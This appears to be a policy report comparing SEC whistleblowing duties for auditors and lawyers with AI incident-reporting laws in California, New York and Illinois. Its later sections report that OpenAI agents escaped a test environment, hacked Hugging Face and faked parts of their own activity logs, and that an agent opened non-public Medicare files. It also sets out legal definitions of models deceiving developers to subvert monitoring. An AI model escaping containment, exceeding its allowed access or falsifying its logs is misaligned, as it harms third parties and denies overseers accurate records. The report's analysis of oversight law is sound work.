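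4. The company must notify the SEC within one business day after the board receives the report, and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the auditor does not receive the copy in that time, it has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC.

An auditor that resigns must still send the report by the same deadline, even though the statute lists resigning and reporting as alternatives at the last step.

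The auditor has to report an illegal act to the board only if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the financial statements, that senior management has not taken timely and appropriate action, and that the board has not made it do so. The auditor must also reasonably expect this failure to justify resigning or departing from its standard audit report. It need not report an act with little effect on the accounts beyond the audit committee, and a company can keep one with a material effect from reaching the SEC by this route if it corrects the problem in time.

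Suppose an auditor finds that a manufacturer has recorded $40 million in sales to a customer who never ordered anything. The chief financial officer promises to correct the figures but does not, and the audit committee accepts his excuses. The auditor reports to the board on a Monday, so the company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday. If the auditor has no copy of the notice by then, it must send the SEC its report by the end of Wednesday. The steps before Monday have no fixed deadline, and the parties could argue for weeks about what counts as "timely".

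The company's duty to notify the SEC resembles the agency head's duty to forward a seven-day letter, but section 10A, unlike the law on seven-day letters, also provides a fallback if the recipient does nothing.

The section bars private lawsuits over any finding, conclusion or statement in the auditor's report to the SEC, so a client cannot sue over a mistaken accusation. If an auditor wilfully fails to take the final steps, the SEC can impose a civil penalty on the firm and anyone else who caused the failure.

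Since 2002 a company's audit committee, rather than its management, has had to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. The company must provide the funding the committee considers appropriate. A chief executive therefore lacks the power over the auditor's fee that the housing agency's director had over the inspector general's budget. The auditor still depends on the company's directors for its next contract.

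### How many reports the SEC received

GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) counted six reports under section 10A by 14 December 1999 and 23 more by 15 May 2003. SEC officials said they investigated all 29. When GAO did its count, the SEC had brought actions against eight of the companies, was still investigating ten, and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action. Some of those companies had gone out of business, and others had fixed the problem after talking to the SEC.

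The number of reports has stayed low. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) gives an average of about five a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in total. Outsiders had little information in the years between this count and the one the SEC gave GAO in 2003. Francine McKenna, who writes about auditing, asked the SEC for the reports from January 2007 to September 2011 and for the number filed each year. According to McKenna (2012), the SEC withheld both because its rules treat the reports as confidential investigative records. It is reasonable to keep the reports themselves confidential, since an accusation may be wrong and publicity could warn a suspect. But confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold the number filed, since the SEC had already given GAO a count.

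John Dingell, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, had asked GAO for the review and called the figures "abysmal". He compared the 29 reports with 150 accounting cases that the SEC had brought in only 14 months. But most of those cases may not have required a report, because the auditor may not have known about the misconduct or the company may have corrected it.

The accountants' professional institute told GAO that auditors filed few reports because boards and managers usually act once an auditor warns them. SEC officials agreed that this happened but thought some auditors might also be deciding that a report was unnecessary. According to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000), the officials had looked for missing reports and found seven cases in which an auditor might have needed to file one. They cleared four after a closer look and were still pursuing the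 other three. Even three missing reports would be significant, because auditors had filed only six by then.

The SEC now attributes the low number of reports to the section's "high reporting threshold". It also believes the duty gives auditors more leverage to make management correct illegal acts. Compliance Week, a trade publication, likewise calls section 10A a "quiet but powerful force". As with the seven-day letter, counting reports cannot show whether this claim is true.

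*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed 10 per cent of them and the SEC 7 per cent. The sample leaves out any fraud that a company quietly corrected after a warning from its auditor, so it understates what auditors achieve. But among the frauds that did become public, auditors had usually either missed the problem or not been the ones to reveal it.

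The duty to report depends on what the auditor knows, which could reward an auditor for not looking closely. The requirement to include detection procedures in every audit counters this incentive and is easier to enforce than the duty to report. In April 2011 the SEC sanctioned Indian member firms of the PwC accounting network over their audits of Satyam, whose fraud they had missed. The SEC faulted the firms under section 10A for inadequate procedures and did not accuse them of knowing about the fraud and staying silent.

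By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, the first in October 2000. Six had been settled. In five, the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC, and in the sixth they paid money. When McKenna asked about similar actions between 2007 and September 2011, the SEC found no record of any. That period included the financial crisis, so either auditors had become much more diligent about reporting or the SEC had largely stopped enforcing this part of the section.

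The reports are secret, but investors may still get a hint of trouble because a company must publicly disclose its auditor's departure and certain disagreements with the auditor. In two months of 2011, more than 24 companies based in China disclosed auditor resignations, accounting irregularities or both. Some of the auditors' resignation letters mentioned possible illegal acts under section 10A. McKenna asked whether those auditors had also reported to the SEC, but outsiders could not find out. Most departures are less informative. GAO put the number of disclosures of auditor changes at about 2,800 in fiscal year 2002, and few of those changes can have involved a crime.

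### What lawyers must do inside the company

After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent companies before it. The resulting rules (17 CFR Part 205) took effect on 5 August 2003, according to New England Biz Law Update's *New SEC Rules On Attorney Conduct Take Center Stage* (2003). They apply to in-house and outside lawyers, including those who advise on documents a company will file with the SEC.

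A lawyer's duty begins with "evidence of a material violation". The violation can be a material breach of securities law, a material breach of fiduciary duty (the duty of directors and executives to act in the company's interest), or a similar breach of federal or state law. The SEC (2012) text of the rules defines such evidence as credible evidence from which it would be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer "not to conclude" that a violation is reasonably likely. A lawyer therefore does not break the rule by staying silent when sensible colleagues could disagree about the evidence. But the rule covers violations that are about to occur, so a lawyer may have to act before any damage is done.

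The lawyer must report the evidence immediately to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer then investigates and, unless he or she reasonably believes that there is no violation, must take all reasonable steps to make the company respond appropriately. If the lawyer does not receive an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer takes the evidence to the audit committee or, if the company has none, to another committee of outside directors or the full board. A lawyer who reasonably believes that telling the executives would be futile may go straight to the directors.

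A weakness of this escalation process is that a second lawyer's opinion can end it. With the directors' consent, a company can hire another lawyer to review the evidence. If that lawyer advises that the company has a "colorable defense", meaning an argument that is not frivolous, the company counts as having responded appropriately and the first lawyer need do nothing more. A company that has broken the law may still have such a defense. Because the directors must consent to the review, they will at least know that someone has raised a problem.

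If the directors do not respond appropriately either, the lawyer's last required step is to explain the objection to them and to the executives. A company can set up a special compliance committee of outside directors in advance. A lawyer who reports to this committee has satisfied the duty, and the committee can vote to notify the SEC if the company ignores its recommendations.

### The fight over noisy withdrawal

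Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Implementing Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* notes that the rules also describe when a lawyer "may disclose" confidential information to the SEC without the client's consent. Section 205.3(d) permits disclosure when the lawyer reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or investors, or to prevent perjury or a fraud on the SEC. It also permits disclosure to repair a substantial financial injury from a material violation if the company used the lawyer's services to cause it.

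The SEC's original proposal, in November 2002, went further by requiring a "noisy withdrawal" when a company failed to respond appropriately. An outside lawyer would have had to stop representing the company and tell the SEC that the reason was "professional considerations". According to Mondaq (2002), which publishes law firms' commentary, outside and in-house lawyers would also have had to disavow any SEC filing they believed to be inaccurate.

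The phrase "professional considerations" would have revealed no details, but the SEC would have known what it meant. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *SEC Plan Takes Disclosure Too Far* called it a code phrase and argued that the proposal conflicted with California's rules on client confidences. It also objected that a lawyer's judgment would replace that of the directors, who are responsible for running the company. The Association of the Bar of the City of New York predicted that clients would exclude lawyers from meetings where they might hear something worrying. Lawyers excluded from those meetings would be unable to report misconduct discussed there or talk clients out of it.

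Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, answered that the SEC had the authority to override state standards for lawyers who appear before it. The final rules support this, because they override any conflicting state standard. The prediction about meetings was harder to answer, but it was only a prediction. It also applies to some extent to the duty the SEC did adopt, since an executive planning a fraud already has reason to avoid a lawyer who must tell the directors.

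In January 2003 the SEC adopted the internal reporting duty and postponed noisy withdrawal. It explained that Congress's 180-day deadline applied only to the internal duty, and that commenters had wanted more time. Public Citizen blamed the postponement on pressure from groups representing corporate lawyers and their clients.

The SEC also proposed a compromise that would have required lawyers to withdraw in fewer situations and the company to disclose a withdrawal publicly within two days, according to the SEC's announcement. If the company didn't disclose it, the lawyer could have told the SEC but would not have had to, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Rule on Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys*. Like section 10A, this version would have made the company report first. The SEC took comments on it until April 2003 but never adopted either version.

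### Why a duty differs from a permission

An auditor who must report wrongdoing can tell an angry client that the law leaves no choice. If a lawyer is only permitted to report, the client can treat the decision to do so as disloyalty. The SEC can punish an auditor for failing to make a required report, but it cannot punish a lawyer for not making an optional one. Professionals who depend on a client's fees will often find a reason not to report when they have the choice.

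The argument for permitting reports instead of requiring them is that this does less damage to trust. Confidentiality matters more to a lawyer's work than to an auditor's, because people need to be able to ask a lawyer whether a plan is legal before they carry it out, while an auditor's opinion is meant for investors. Companies are also less able to avoid auditors than lawyers. An executive can leave a lawyer out of a meeting, but a listed company must have an audit, and a replacement auditor would have the same duty to report.

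AI safety teams are closer to the lawyers in this respect. Executives can often decide which test results the team sees, and no general federal law requires the team's approval before a model is released. A duty to report outside the company could therefore lead executives to tell the team less, unless the law also guaranteed the team access to information.

### What AI safety work lacks

An auditor or lawyer can compare what a company did with a law, whereas an AI safety team more often finds that a model might cause harm after release, or that a test was too weak to rule this out. California's definition of a critical safety incident gives the team a legal standard for some events, but a dangerous decision may break no law. The lawyers' rule covers violations that are "about to occur", but these must still be violations of a law.

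Section 10A would help only in a few cases. If a developer had registered its shares with the SEC, a breach of California's AI law would count as an illegal act, but a reckless release that broke no law would not. The auditor would also have to learn of the breach, and its effect on the accounts would have to be material.

AI safety staff also need no professional licence. The SEC can suspend an accountant from practising before it, which threatens the accountant's career and not just one job. That threat also gives the accountant a good reason to refuse a manager who wants silence. To impose a similar duty on AI researchers, a legislature would have to create a register or rely on fines. Anthropic's draft bill would start with a register of outside evaluators.

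The third requirement, a regulator able to use the report, is partly in place. The SEC's chief accountant logs each report and passes it to the enforcement division, which handled about 600 cases in the year before GAO's 2003 review. Nearly a quarter of them involved accounting or auditing, so the division's staff had plenty of practice judging such allegations. California has named state officials who may receive reports from AI safety staff, but those officials also need colleagues who can test whether a warning about a model is true.

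Confidentiality should be less of an obstacle to outside reporting by AI safety staff than it was for lawyers. Company contracts bind the staff to secrecy, but their work does not depend on a client's freedom to seek confidential legal advice. California's protection for covered employees already overrides those contracts in some cases. It permits those employees to report outside the company but does not require them to, much as Part 205 does for lawyers. They also lack the lawyers' duty to take an unresolved problem to the directors.

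## Incident-reporting laws for AI developers in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 doesn't require anyone else to report an incident if the developer fails to, whereas securities law requires a company's auditor to report if the company doesn't.

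### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

California's first attempt was Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the bill would have required annual outside audits of developers' safety practices and a "kill switch" for shutting models down. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, followed a year later with a narrower bill, SB 53, which had neither requirement. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

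*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came out between the two bills and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* how SB 53 applies this approach. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and the state checks their claims. The law is meant to gather evidence for later policy. It does not decide which models are safe enough to release, so it achieves little if the reports are poor.

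### Which companies must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that had more than $500 million in gross revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

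All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework, send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which companies the law covers, because developers' required public reports need not say how much computing power they used. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could name only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. It must consider, among other factors, whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

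### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition has four parts:

- Somebody gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
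- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

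Three of the four parts apply only after someone or something has been harmed. If foreign spies copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organisation, reported that lawmakers had weakened an earlier provision on hacking by limiting it to cases where physical harm occurred.

It is also unclear what counts as harm from a catastrophic risk. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital network without being instructed to and causes $20 million of damage, when it could foreseeably have caused $2 billion. On one reading, the developer must report the attack because a catastrophic risk materialised and did some harm. On another, it need not, because the damage stayed far below $1 billion and so the risk did not materialise. A cautious company would report the attack, but a company that wanted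 to avoid reporting it could rely on the second reading.

The definition was tested in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the text of SB 53 leaves room for doubt. Without an injury or enormous damage, the most likely ground for a report was deception, and outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, but SB 53 exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and only from the part of the definition about deception. That exception is narrower than Mission Local's description of the law as covering incidents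 outside an evaluation. The state would still have had to decide whether the agents were subverting OpenAI's own controls, and whether their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### Deadlines and the Office of Emergency Services

A developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The Act does not define discovery. If engineers notice strange logs on 1 March and conclude on 20 March that a model has been deceiving them, the company could argue that its deadline is 4 April, but a stricter reading would count from the day they noticed the logs and make it 16 March.

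If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, which need not be the Office of Emergency Services. This shorter deadline applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident, so in most cases somebody will have been hurt before the 24 hours begin. The Institute for Law & AI identifies deception by a model as the exception, since it can qualify before any harm occurs.

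The state's incident-report form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of the model. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, so it has less reason to wait until its investigation is complete.

Members of the public may also report incidents, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential online portal for them and for developers. The office must review developers' reports but does not have to review those from the public. That is understandable, because a public form might attract many complaints about chatbots, but a report from a contractor or an outside researcher could go unread among them.

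The Act gives the office no explicit power to order a developer to fix a problem or stop using a model. The office also needs people who can judge whether a developer's account is plausible, and the Institute for Law & AI urges it to obtain specialist help. In one sign that it is doing so, Michael Chen, who worked on *Trust but Verify* at the University of Oxford, has since joined the office.

### Risks from internal use

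Developers use new models internally, sometimes for months, before releasing them. A model that writes code or runs experiments for its developer can do damage that no customer would notice. A large developer must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from internal use.

By default, the developer submits one summary every three months, but it may choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The company being overseen can therefore set any reasonable timetable, which an agency head cannot do.

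The company also writes the summary. The Act does not require it to attach the assessment or to let the safety team that assessed the risk check whether the summary is fair. The prohibition on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives some protection but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A bland summary of an alarming assessment might be misleading, but the state would need the full assessment to find out.

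Inside the office, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. This is sensible because a description of how a model evades its developer's monitoring would interest anyone who wanted to steal or misuse that model.

### Published documents and redaction

Most of what the public learns under SB 53 comes from documents that developers publish themselves. A large developer must post a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

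Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. A small developer's report can be little more than a product description. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. Giving a model to another organisation mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as a release, so a developer can have a model tested without first publishing a report.

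Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 gives nobody an automatic right to the unredacted text, unlike the rule on federal contract audits. The five-year rule preserves that text for investigators who know enough to request it. This is useful after an accident but does little to discourage excessive redaction beforehand.

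### Penalties

A large developer that fails to report an incident, publish a required document or follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is trivial. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit are probably better deterrents.

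Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as large developers, but the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. This gap might matter because a company could train a very powerful model with investors' money before it earns $500 million.

Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks makes their voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that commits to ten specific tests can be sued for skipping one, but a violation would be much harder to prove if it had promised only "appropriate testing."

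### What safety employees may disclose

In most cases, the company must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services only after harm has occurred. An employee has the right to warn of a danger before anyone is hurt, even if the company does not have to report that danger as an incident.

Suppose tests in March show that a new model could give expert help with a biological weapon, and executives at a large developer plan to release it in April with safeguards that the safety team considers weak. Nobody has been hurt, so there is no incident to report. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases the model, but a member of the safety team could go to the state Attorney General in March.

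This protection applies only to covered employees, who may take information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe the information shows either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act.

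The Office of Emergency Services is not one of these recipients, although it receives the company's own reports. An employee who reports a breach of the law to the office should still be protected, because California's general whistleblower law covers disclosures of legal violations to any government agency. But an employee who uses the state's portal to warn about a dangerous release that breaks no law may have neither protection, so the Attorney General's hotline is the safer choice.

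It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the wording probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to a small team that handles catastrophic risks. The Labor Code slightly supports the wider reading, because its own definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes only loss of property. A security engineer who guards against theft of the weights could therefore be a covered employee, even though the company does not have to report a theft that injures nobody.

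The San Francisco Public Press criticised late amendments for excluding thousands of junior staff, freelancers, temporary workers and board members. The criticism is largely right about warnings of lawful dangers, but less so about reports that a developer has broken the law, because the general whistleblower law protects every employee who makes one. A junior engineer with no safety duties would be protected when reporting that the company had concealed an incident or lied about its framework. Neither law protects contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

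An employee must also judge whether a danger is large enough to qualify. A risk to 49 people would not, and neither would a model that might kill hundreds in separate accidents, because the harm must come from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI fears that people will keep quiet because they cannot calculate whether a new kind of risk meets the threshold. The reasonable-cause standard should protect employees who are honestly mistaken about the facts, but it is less reassuring for those who are unsure what might happen.

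Employees who suffer retaliation have fairly strong remedies in court. Once they show that their disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A judge can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, so the threat of a lawsuit matters far more.

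### The anonymous internal channel

A large developer must send monthly updates to any covered employee who uses its anonymous channel, describing the investigation and what the company has done about the concern. At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to have a retaliation claim under SB 53. An employee who reports an honest hunch could therefore have no claim under this provision if managers identify and punish them. In a team of ten specialists, the content of a complaint may easily reveal who made it.

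The quarterly rule is SB 53's closest equivalent to the transmission duty that binds an agency head. The Act sets no threshold of importance, so executives cannot withhold a complaint from the board as too trivial. But it does not require that the board receive the employee's own words, and it sets no deadline for the directors to respond. A complaint that arrives just after one quarterly update could wait almost three months for the next, by which time the company may have released the model.

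If a complaint accuses an officer or director, SB 53 doesn't require the company to share it with that person. On paper, this avoids the conflict of interest that Tulsi Gabbard had over the complaint about her. But the law doesn't say who runs the reporting channel, so an accused chief executive might still supervise the people who investigate.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter than SB 53. The version that passed the legislature in 2025 let the Attorney General seek $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes, and the final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, is closer to California's law, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The New York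 State Senate's published statement of purpose repeats a sentence from SB 53 almost word for word.

The largest remaining difference is the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York's reports go to its Department of Financial Services, where a new office will run the scheme and write detailed rules. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, the form covers the same four items as California's, and members of the public can also use it but cannot sue a developer for breaking the law.

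The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner. This registration rule may prove stronger than a fine, because few developers would want to be excluded from New York, with its banks, law firms and media companies.

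CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found whistleblower protections in most of them but not in New York's RAISE Act. This omission is less serious than it sounds because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and warnings about a serious danger to even one person. A contractor who tests models in New York may be better protected than one in California, despite California's AI-specific rules.

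Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells software to governments. The 72-hour reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, so the official who can sue a developer receives its reports directly. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

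| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for imminent danger | Developers' frameworks and transparency reports, and an anonymised state report each year from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Developers' frameworks and transparency reports, and an annual report by the new office |
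| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, or a suitable authority for imminent danger | Developers' frameworks and transparency reports, and a yearly state report |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions and enforcement methods as nearly identical. From 2027, a developer that operates in all three states will in practice have to prepare its first report of an incident within three days, even though California allows more time. But California's office may still receive its copy more than a week after the offices in the other two states.

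Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. Developers must hire an independent third party each year to check whether they are complying (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold at $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The audit and safety framework requirements both begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Incident reporting and whistleblower protection start a year earlier.

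A compliance audit can catch a developer that did not run a test it promised, but it is less likely to catch one whose promised tests are too weak, since a developer could comply fully with a poor framework. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The audit's value will depend on who receives the findings and whether the developer can soften them first. An unfavourable report could lead to a lawsuit if it reached the Attorney General intact, but it would be little more than advice if it stayed with management.

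The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets shorter deadlines for more severe incidents, as CSIS notes. California shortens its deadline only when there is imminent danger to life.

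### Federal pressure on the state laws

The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order that threatens Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and this one did not stop New York from completing its law or Illinois from passing one. Congress could override all three laws, but as of September 2026 it had not passed a comprehensive federal AI law. In November, Ziosi and colleagues were still writing about how California should implement SB 53.

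SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, even if the federal rule does not require reports to California. Developers would then avoid filing twice, but the state could stop receiving reports about accidents within its borders.

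OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis for a national standard and calls the approach "reverse federalism". OpenAI would benefit from following one set of rules instead of several. A developer may also prefer laws it already knows how to comply with over those Congress might write after a serious accident.

### The first year under SB 53

The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported to California. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual report by 1 January 2027. The State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed that no report had been filed yet.

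Legislators were not much better informed. At the hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that when the law passed, no frontier company's models had met its thresholds for an incident report. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a lack of reports means that nothing reportable happened or that developers failed to report incidents.

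In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported in September that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The allegation remains unproven, but the group could make it only because OpenAI's commitment was public and anyone could check whether the assessments had been published. Outsiders could not check whether a confidential incident report existed.

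Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack, so the state can look into an event even if it is found not to be a reportable incident. Wiener thinks the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the hack.

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would address the kind of failure that happened at Hugging Face. But unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect such an attack and have no obligation to report it to the state.

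### Whether confidentiality leads to more reports

Under SB 53, California's public records law does not cover incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, or reports from covered employees. The exemption applies to whole documents and has no end date, so the state can withhold an entire accident report from a journalist who requests it ten years after the accident.

The objection to keeping incident reports private is that the people exposed to a danger may never hear of it. Hospitals and power companies that use a model cannot protect themselves against a fault known only to its developer and a few officials, and voters cannot judge whether the state responded well. The argument for privacy is that companies will report more often and more frankly.

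This reply makes the most sense where reporting is voluntary. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with less powerful models, and few companies would volunteer embarrassing incidents for publication. The law already requires reports for frontier models, so secrecy should not be needed to obtain them. It could still help in borderline cases, because a lawyer who is unsure whether an event meets the definition may advise a client to report it only if the report will not be made public.

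There is little evidence that confidentiality leads developers to report more incidents. California has not yet published a figure for the reports it has received, and neither New York's law nor Illinois' has taken effect. The SEC keeps auditors' reports of illegal acts confidential and still receives very few. Both the SEC's reporting threshold and California's are high, so confidentiality alone is unlikely to produce many reports in California.

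The legislature itself gave a different reason. The California constitution requires it to justify any limit on public access to official documents, and it said the reports might contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to keep a report secret while a model is still dangerous or a stolen copy is still missing. It is much weaker once the developer has fixed the fault, and it never justifies hiding the number of reports.

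*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers share safety-critical information without fully publishing it. They would give it to the government and to one another, and give the key parts to independent experts in universities and civil society. Developers could then check their own models for faults that others had reported. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention other developers or outside experts.

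The annual report is meant to give the public some information, but the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to anonymise and aggregate it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so any useful detail may identify the company, and the office will be tempted to leave it out. Anonymising would work well with thousands of hospitals or airlines. The office must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

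The office could publish the number of reports, which part of the definition each one met and whether the developer had fixed the problem, without giving an attacker much help. Naming the developer would be more contentious, because it could discourage the borderline reports that confidentiality is supposed to encourage. Under SB 53, the state "may" send legislators the underlying reports but does not have to, so a committee chair who reads in January that the office reviewed four incidents will have no right to see what they were.

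## Who was told, and when, in OpenAI's 2026 incidents

Until California publishes its first annual report on AI incidents, due in January 2027, the best evidence of how a developer discloses incidents comes from two break-ins by OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. In June 2026 an agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July hundreds of other agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected the attack with its agents. It told the Australian government at least 29 days after its security team recorded the Medicare incident, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public.

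### The Safety and Security Committee

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that develops OpenAI's models, and each has its own board. The company took its present form in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to a restructuring in return for commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Delaware's terms. California's terms are in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), which neither side can end alone.

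Both sets of terms protect the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and releasing models. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The memorandum also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An inspector general has no comparable power. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits.

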